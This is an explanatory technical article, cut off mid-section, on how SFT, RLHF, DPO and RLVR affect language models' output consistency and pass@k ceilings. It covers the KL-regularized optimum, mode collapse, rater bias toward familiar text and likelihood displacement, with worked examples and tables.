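# Does Preference Fine-Tuning Trade Consistency for a Higher Ceiling?

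## The question, the training stages and the measures

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then tune it to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. Preference fine-tuning is the part of this tuning that uses judgments about which of two responses is better. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Tuning can therefore change two separate properties of the model. Its consistency is how similar its repeated attempts are, and its ceiling is what it can solve at least once when it gets many attempts.

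Tuning could raise the ceiling at the expense of consistency, so that the model occasionally solves problems its untuned version never could, but not reliably. It could also improve consistency and lower the ceiling, so that the model nearly always solves the problems within its reach but can no longer solve some that the untuned version would have solved by the fortieth try. Most of the evidence on tasks with a single reply points to a lower ceiling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts more likely. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained versions did better when each model got one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when each got tens or hundreds. The main exceptions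 come from training on multi-turn tasks and from methods that optimize for success over many attempts.

### The training stages

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in raw text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability assigned to the actual next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a shorter phase on long documents.

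Pretraining produces a base model, whose answers vary roughly as the training text varies. This variety follows from the objective, which rewards matching the whole distribution, but it makes the model a poor assistant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to have learned that the misconception exists, but not to assert it in half of its replies.

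Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, now on the tokens of the example response, so the model learns to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 was turned into InstructGPT. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from hired contractors. The Olmo 3 "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written by other language models. After SFT, the model replies in the expected form. But imitation has limits. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made their own model worse.

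Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in comparisons. Contractors for Ouyang and colleagues ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks up into pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. From these pairs the team trained a reward model $r$, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response and returns a single number. Its loss for one pair is

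$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$. Then the language model writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximize

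$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty is there partly to preserve diversity and keep the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers, which bears directly on consistency. People like the resulting model better. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training target is noisy, since the contractors who labeled the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

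Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes in the same kind of pairs, plus a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

so training raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one, each relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective, and under their assumptions the two share an optimum. The word "preference" has become rather loose here. Nobody compared the 200,000 pairs behind Olmo 3 Think one by one. The preferred response came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a sibling about a fiftieth of its size, on the assumption that the large model's answer is generally better.

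Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses prompts and a verifier, a program that checks whether an output is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs test cases, and for instructions with explicit constraints, it tests each constraint. Open-ended chat has no verifier, so another language model scores the response from 0 to 1. The usual algorithms are PPO and GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The Olmo 3 Think run used about 105,000 prompts, and the Olmo team dropped the KL penalty.

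With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability of solving it in one attempt. RLVR therefore optimizes average single-attempt accuracy on its training prompts. The basic objective has no term for success over many attempts or for the spread of answers.

Developers no longer run these stages once each in a fixed order. DeepSeek-R1, the open model that made this kind of reasoning training famous, alternated SFT and reinforcement learning twice, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the frontier recipe as a loop for that reason. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a short DPO run and then three reinforcement learning runs with SFT in between. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a distillation stage, in which a teacher model supplies target probabilities for text the student has written, followed by a single stage that mixes reward models and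 verifiers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialist models into one.

Researchers can't tell from a finished model alone which training stage changed its consistency. They also need the intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 appears often in the literature because its developers released all of these. For instance, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced 13 of them in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

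### Sampling and temperature

To write a response, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and repeats. Temperature $T$ enters where the scores become probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ they become 94% and 6%, and at $T=2$ they become 67% and 33%. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the model always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so repeated attempts are in principle identical. Many evaluations also set a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens that holds at least 95% of the probability.

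Anyone running a model can make its output more consistent without any training, by lowering the temperature. The best setting depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured this for Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code. For one of the smaller versions, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred.

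Sampling temperature complicates every comparison of a base model with a tuned one. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature controls the comparison, but it also makes the base model's outputs less varied than they would be at its recommended setting, so a diversity gap measured this way is probably an underestimate.

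### Measures for repeated attempts

For a given problem, model and set of sampling settings, let $p$ be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Each common measure is a function of $p$, averaged over the problems in a benchmark.

Pass@1 is the average of $p$, and most headline scores are estimates of it. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, Ettinger and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Their 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO, 72.5% after RLVR and 78.1% after running RLVR for about three times as long. These figures fit a trade in either direction, because a higher average can come from solving new problems occasionally or from solving the old ones more often.

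Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for one problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Nobody observes $p$ directly. The obvious shortcut is to draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and put $c/n$ in place of $p$, but this gives answers that are too low on average, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function and noise in the estimate of $p$ pushes its average up. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. Their estimator asks a different question: if someone picked $k$ of the $n$ samples without replacement, how likely is it that all of them are wrong? That gives

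$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is exactly right on average for any $n \geq k$. With ten samples, one of them correct, and $k=5$, the estimator returns 0.50 and the shortcut returns 0.41. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for values of $k$ up to 100. The proof needs the samples to be independent draws for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds people breaking when they let $n$ count the test cases run on a single program.

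In this literature, a model's ceiling means its pass@k at a large $k$ (some papers say "coverage" or "reasoning boundary"). The $k$ has to be stated because a model gives almost every string some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They base their argument on values that a laboratory can run, such as 128 and 1,024.

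Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ attempts at a problem succeed. For one problem with success rate $p$, it equals $p^k$, and it is estimated from $c$ successes in $n$ attempts as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure for simulated customer service, where an agent that rebooks a flight correctly in only six calls out of ten is not much use. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%. It was higher because the agent completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of consistency unless we also know how the successes are spread across problems.

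Pass@k assumes that something can recognize a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that has seen the tests and picks the best of $k$ samples. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem. With a hundred samples per problem and the unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they chose without the tests, taking the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

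That last procedure is a form of best-of-n, which draws $n$ samples, scores them all and keeps the top one. The score can come from the model's own probabilities or from a reward model. A perfect scorer makes best-of-n equal to pass@n, but a poor one can make it worse than picking a sample at random.

Majority voting needs no scorer. The user draws many samples and takes the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, hypothesizing that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It works only for answers that can be counted, such as numbers, which rules out essays. It can also fail on a problem that pass@k counts as solved, if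 one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Even with a good verifier of final answers, pass@$k$ can overstate a model's ability when $k$ is large. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99%. Yue and colleagues therefore read samples of the mathematical reasoning by hand to check that correct answers did not rest on wrong arguments. Lucky answers are less of a problem for code, since a program seldom passes a full set of tests by chance.

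### Ten problems

A hypothetical case with ten problems shows how much these measures can differ. The base model solves each problem with probability 0.1. The tuned model solves each of six problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10% | 54% |
| Pass@8 | 57% | 60% |
| Pass@64 | 99.9% | 60% |
| Pass^8 | almost 0 | 26% |
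| Mean of p(1−p) | 0.09 | 0.054 |

On one attempt, the tuned model's success rate is more than five times the base model's. By the ninth attempt the base model has overtaken it (61% against 60%), at a point called the crossover. With 64 attempts the base model solves almost every problem, while the tuned model stays at 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model is therefore the better choice for someone who has a reliable verifier and can run 64 attempts, but it is no use to someone who needs all eight of eight attempts to be right.

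Pass@k has to be computed for each problem and then averaged. Putting the tuned model's average of 54% into $1-(1-p)^{64}$ instead gives practically 100%, when the true figure is 60%.

The four zeros are idealized. If tuning had left the model able to solve each of those problems in one attempt out of 1,000 on average, it would have a 6% chance of solving each one within 64 attempts and a 63% chance within 1,000. A measured drop at $k=64$ doesn't show whether a solution is gone or has only become rare, though for many practical purposes the difference doesn't matter.

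Real models can also differ in reliability with no visible difference in ceiling. Karouzos and colleagues found that every Olmo 3 checkpoint they tested had a pass@16 of 94% to 97% on GSM8K, but the base model was right on 56% of individual attempts and the final Think model on 93%.

### Consistent, right, and consistent across what?

The last row of the table measures consistency directly, as the variance of a single attempt's success or failure. This variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The average variance over the ten problems falls from 0.09 to 0.054, so the tuned model is more consistent. Two attempts at the same problem agree on success or failure 89% of the time, up from 82%.

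The fall in variance comes entirely from the four problems that the tuned model now fails every time. On the six problems it has learned to solve, the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, exactly what it was at $p=0.1$. Low variance is therefore not good in itself, since a model can become more consistent by becoming consistently wrong.

Reliability means consistent success, so it needs a measure that counts only successes, such as pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to individual tasks, separating those an agent solves on every run from those it solves on only some. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure how much of a model's accuracy remains when it must succeed on all three runs. In the ten-problem case, that ratio is 1% for the base model and 81% for the tuned one. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports pass@k and pass^k together as upper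 and lower bounds, and treats a wide gap between them as a sign that an agent can sometimes do a task but can't be relied on to do it.

All of these measures depend only on whether attempts succeed or fail. Two failed attempts may give the same wrong answer or unrelated ones, and two correct proofs may use different methods. Output diversity is how much the responses differ in wording, meaning or method, and it can fall while every success rate stays the same.

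Everything so far concerns repeated samples from one trained model with fixed weights. Training again with the same recipe but a different random seed or order of examples produces a model with its own values of $p$, and it may fail on four other problems. A recipe could produce models that each behave very consistently but disagree with one another, so low variance between samples is not evidence of low variance between training runs.

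Published error bars often describe neither quantity. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each and report how much the total score moved: a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and about 0.25 on the MATH benchmark. These figures measure sampling noise in the average over all the questions in a test, which hides how much individual answers vary. A model that tossed a coin on each of 10,000 questions would score 50% with a standard deviation of only half a point, even though none of its individual answers would be dependable. Evidence on the variance between training runs is scarcer because each run is expensive. The reinforcement learning stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 15 days. The team ran it again on faster infrastructure and reports similar performance, but comparing the overall scores of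 two runs doesn't show whether the two models solve the same problems.

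## Why RLHF and DPO concentrate a model on fewer answers

RLHF rewards responses that people prefer and penalizes movement away from the starting model. With the penalties developers usually choose, the exact solution to this objective puts nearly all the probability on the answer most people prefer, even if the majority is modest. In practice, training stops short of that solution and sometimes moves the model toward a different distribution.

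### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$ and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (usually the SFT model), the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $y$ is a complete response drawn from the model $\pi$, and $r$ and $\beta$ are the reward and the penalty strength, as before. The KL divergence is

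$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely produces.

The optimum takes only a few lines of algebra, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out as a short proof. Write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and put everything under one sum:

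$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best model is $\pi^*$, the reference distribution with every response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update on evidence, with the reference as the prior. A smaller $\beta$ gives the same evidence more weight.

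DPO aims at the same target. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the model itself in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss, here with its terms regrouped:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right).$$

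The bracket measures how far training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one.

### A 60% majority becomes a 98% share

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of people prefer A. Under the preference model that RLHF and DPO both assume, $p = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$, so the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Inserting this gap into the optimum gives

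$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyzes this case and puts the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula therefore raises people's odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 60% of people prefer A and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the tuned model gives answer A 98% of the time.

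| Share of people who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | practically 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

How much this lowers the ceiling varies across the table. With a 60–40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, answer B still has a probability of 1.7%, so it has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in 128 responses. With an 80–20 split and the same $\beta$, the chance of it appearing in 128 responses is about 1 in 8,000.

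Splits of that size are common. If InstructGPT's contractors had split in the same proportion on every comparison, their 73% agreement rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16. With that split, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ favors the majority answer by roughly 15 million to 1.

Slocum and colleagues argue that the same applies to wording, and that a model at the optimum would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people barely care which. The table shows that this depends on $\beta$. A 51–49 preference becomes 60–40 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98–2 at $\beta = 0.01$. If people are exactly indifferent, the reference odds don't change.

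If the reference model gave two answers equally often, a model tuned at $\beta = 1$ would give each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it. Developers use a smaller $\beta$ because real reference models favor some answers over others. Suppose the reference gives a poor answer 90% of the time, and 80% of people prefer the good one. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model would still give the poor answer more than two-thirds of the time, whereas at $\beta = 0.1$ it would almost never give it. But a $\beta$ small enough to remove poor answers also removes answers that a large minority of people like.

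### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, also trace a bias to KL regularization. They show that this bias occurs even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and call its extreme form "preference collapse". But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward, and describes the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

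The 2026 account is clearer on this point. Xiao and colleagues themselves prove that without a penalty, the best model always gives the highest-scoring response, even if only a 51% majority prefers it. The penalty restrains that tendency, but as Slocum and colleagues correctly identify, its single setting, $\beta$, controls two effects. The negative KL divergence equals the entropy of the model (how spread out its responses are) plus the average log-probability of those responses under the reference. Developers who lower $\beta$ to move away from the reference's flaws therefore also weaken the incentive for spread.

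GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the general case. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model settling on one or a few of many good outputs. Most earlier work treated it as a failure of exploration or optimization, but GX-Chen and colleagues ask what a perfect optimizer would produce. For any two responses, $Z$ cancels from the ratio:

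$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy grows exponentially with the reward gap divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely.

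When the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and $\beta$ drops out, so a rare correct solution stays exactly as rare, relative to a common one, as it was under the reference model. This is the normal case in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1.

When one response has a higher reward and the other has a higher reference probability, $\beta$ determines which one the trained model favors. In one simulation, two good outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. The formula predicts that the preference flips at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

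GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on a task where the model earned a reward of 1 for printing either "1" or "2" in the right format. Over a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favored. The formula predicts less collapse than this, because equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The runs that settled on "2" are especially hard to explain by the optimum, and suggest that the training process itself contributes to the collapse. Two models trained with the same recipe could therefore each be perfectly consistent and still disagree.

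*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce. The proof is sound, but it defines collapse as a probability of exactly zero. A response with one chance in $10^{43}$ doesn't meet that definition, but it would almost certainly never appear, even in a million samples.

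### Would the other KL direction help?

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty above is the "reverse" KL, and swapping its arguments to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ gives the "forward" KL. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it lets a model ignore parts of a target distribution, and forward KL as mass-covering. This seems to imply that forward KL preserves diversity.

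GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook contrast applies to models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model can in principle match any target, so the shape of the target matters more. They show that the forward penalty has a different optimum, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This target can also collapse, and it still leaves equally rewarded responses in their old proportions. Xiao and colleagues likewise find that the bias they identified remains when a broader family of divergences replaces KL.

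*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) disagrees about the practical importance, arguing that the field has overlooked the divergence as a way to stop pass@k from falling during RLVR.

The 60–40 example shows how both sides can have a point, since the direction of the KL matters little for typical behavior but potentially a great deal for the ceiling. With an indifferent reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the minority answer has a probability of 11% under the forward optimum and 1.7% under the reverse optimum. At $\beta = 0.01$, those probabilities fall to 1.2% and about two in a billion billion. Both optima concentrate on the majority answer, and a user making a single attempt at $\beta = 0.01$ would hardly notice the difference. But a hundred attempts would produce the minority answer at least once about 70% of the time under the forward penalty and almost never under the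 reverse one.

### Raters prefer familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters' preferences themselves push models toward conventional answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge statements truer when they are easy to process. If raters do the same with text, the more familiar of two equally good responses will get a higher reward.

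Zhang and colleagues model the reward as $r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ plus noise, using the log-probability under a base model as a measure of how typical a text is. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ sharpens the reference distribution, much as a lower temperature would. If the reference model generates one of two equally funny jokes twice as often as the other, unbiased raters would leave the odds at 2 to 1. The odds become 4 to 1 if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and about 1,000 to 1 if $\alpha$ is nine times $\beta$.

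To test for the bias, the team took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair had the same correctness rating, but the more probable one still tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

This is good evidence that raters lean toward typical text, though equally correct responses aren't necessarily equally good, and the more probable response may also have been clearer. The size of the effect on a trained model is harder to estimate. The team fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, but the exponent applies to the probability of the whole response. Using $\alpha = 0.57$ directly in the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives an exponent of 6.7. If raters respond to the per-token average, the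 exponent is only about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more comparisons reduces random error in the reward model but also makes it learn the raters' bias more precisely. The paper reports that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow outputs, since it left them either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset. Raters' preference for familiar answers could also lead a model to favor one of several answers that a correct reward would score equally. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models gave the same option in over 94% of calls where the prompt called for an even spread, although that finding doesn't show how much of this comes from the raters.

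### Real training stops short of the optimum

The formulas describe a fully optimized model, but developers stop training much earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. If so, the nominal $\beta$ is a poor guide to how concentrated a particular model is. Stopping early reduces the concentration, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it can't remove the bias, because training still moves the model toward the same target.

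Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often models gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On common preference datasets, most of the tuned models they tested did so less than 60% of the time. For four of them, including Llama 2 7B Chat, the team also calculated what a perfectly optimized model would score. The typical ideal score was between 73% and 99%, and the actual scores were 19 to 59 points lower. Part of the gap comes from length, since preferred responses tend to be longer and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. But correcting for length raised the four models' scores only from about 41% to about 54%.

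The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if it remains the less likely of the two. Suppose that both responses have 250 tokens and that the reference model makes the rejected one 22% more probable per token. The rejected response is then about $e^{50}$ times as probable overall. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007 before the preferred response became the more likely one. In a DPO experiment with Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point.

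A 60% majority for one full-length response over another will not usually give it a 98% share, because the reference model's odds between two long texts can easily be far more lopsided than 58 to 1. The two-answer formula is most realistic for short answers, or for broad choices such as which opinion to express.

DPO can also move probability to responses that nobody preferred. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, which can rise even when both probabilities fall. If the preferred response goes from 40% to 8% and the rejected one from 40% to 1%, the loss falls, but 71 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that are not in the data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a drop in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement".

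DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. In an experiment with a single prompt and one-word answers, training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. This happens because of how the model represents words. It scores each candidate by comparing an internal vector with that word's vector, and DPO shifts the internal vector along the difference between the preferred and rejected words' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so most of what they share, including their negative meaning, cancels out. The remaining difference can point toward an unrelated word or an opposite one.

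The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations largely prevented the drop. Displacement can therefore concentrate a DPO-trained model on an answer that no rater saw, although it is sometimes harmless, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes".

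### When the favored answer is right

Concentration helps if the favored answer is correct. Slocum and colleagues note that when raters disagree because some make random mistakes, overweighting the majority works like a vote and filters out those mistakes.

Suppose every question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference model picks each half the time. Raters split 60–40 on every question, and the majority is right on 80% of them. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises pass@1 from 50% to 79% and lowers pass@64 from nearly 100% to 93%. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 raises pass@1 by only one more point but lowers pass@64 to 80%, because the model now never gives the right answer on questions where the majority is wrong.

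Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, versions that used a higher temperature or a modified objective to produce more varied output did worse than ordinary DPO on a single attempt but overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

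## What preference tuning does to diversity, quality and repeated sampling

Experiments confirm that tuned models give more similar answers, but preference tuning causes only part of this. In the most detailed study, one line of models lost most of its variety during SFT, before preference tuning began. The ceiling can also rise as variety falls. In the same study, models that had lost about two-thirds of their variety often solved more problems in 16 attempts than their base model did.

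### RLHF compared with SFT

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), is an early systematic comparison of SFT and RLHF models built from the same base, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. One pair of models summarized Reddit posts, and the other followed general instructions. They trained the reward model for summaries on about 64,000 human comparisons. The KL penalty was $\beta = 0.05$, low enough that the theoretical optimum would turn a modest majority into near-certainty.

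For each of 500 prompts, the team drew 16 responses at temperature 1 and used three measures of how much they differed. The first counts distinct word sequences, corrected for length. The second converts responses to vectors with Sentence-BERT, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and averages the distance between them. The third uses a classifier to detect whether sentences from two responses contradict or follow from each other.

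GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each response with a reference answer. The test included both prompts that resembled the training data and prompts that didn't, such as news articles for the summarization models and requests with several dependent steps for the instruction models.

RLHF models beat SFT models on both kinds of prompt, and their advantage was larger on prompts less like the training data. But their responses to any one prompt were much less varied. Responses to different prompts also became more alike on some measures, which suggests that the models had acquired a general style as well as a narrower range of answers to each prompt. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between diversity and generalization, meaning good performance on unfamiliar inputs. Neither task has a verifier, though, so the experiment can't show whether the lost responses included solutions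 that were absent from the remaining ones.

Later studies differ on which training stage reduces diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

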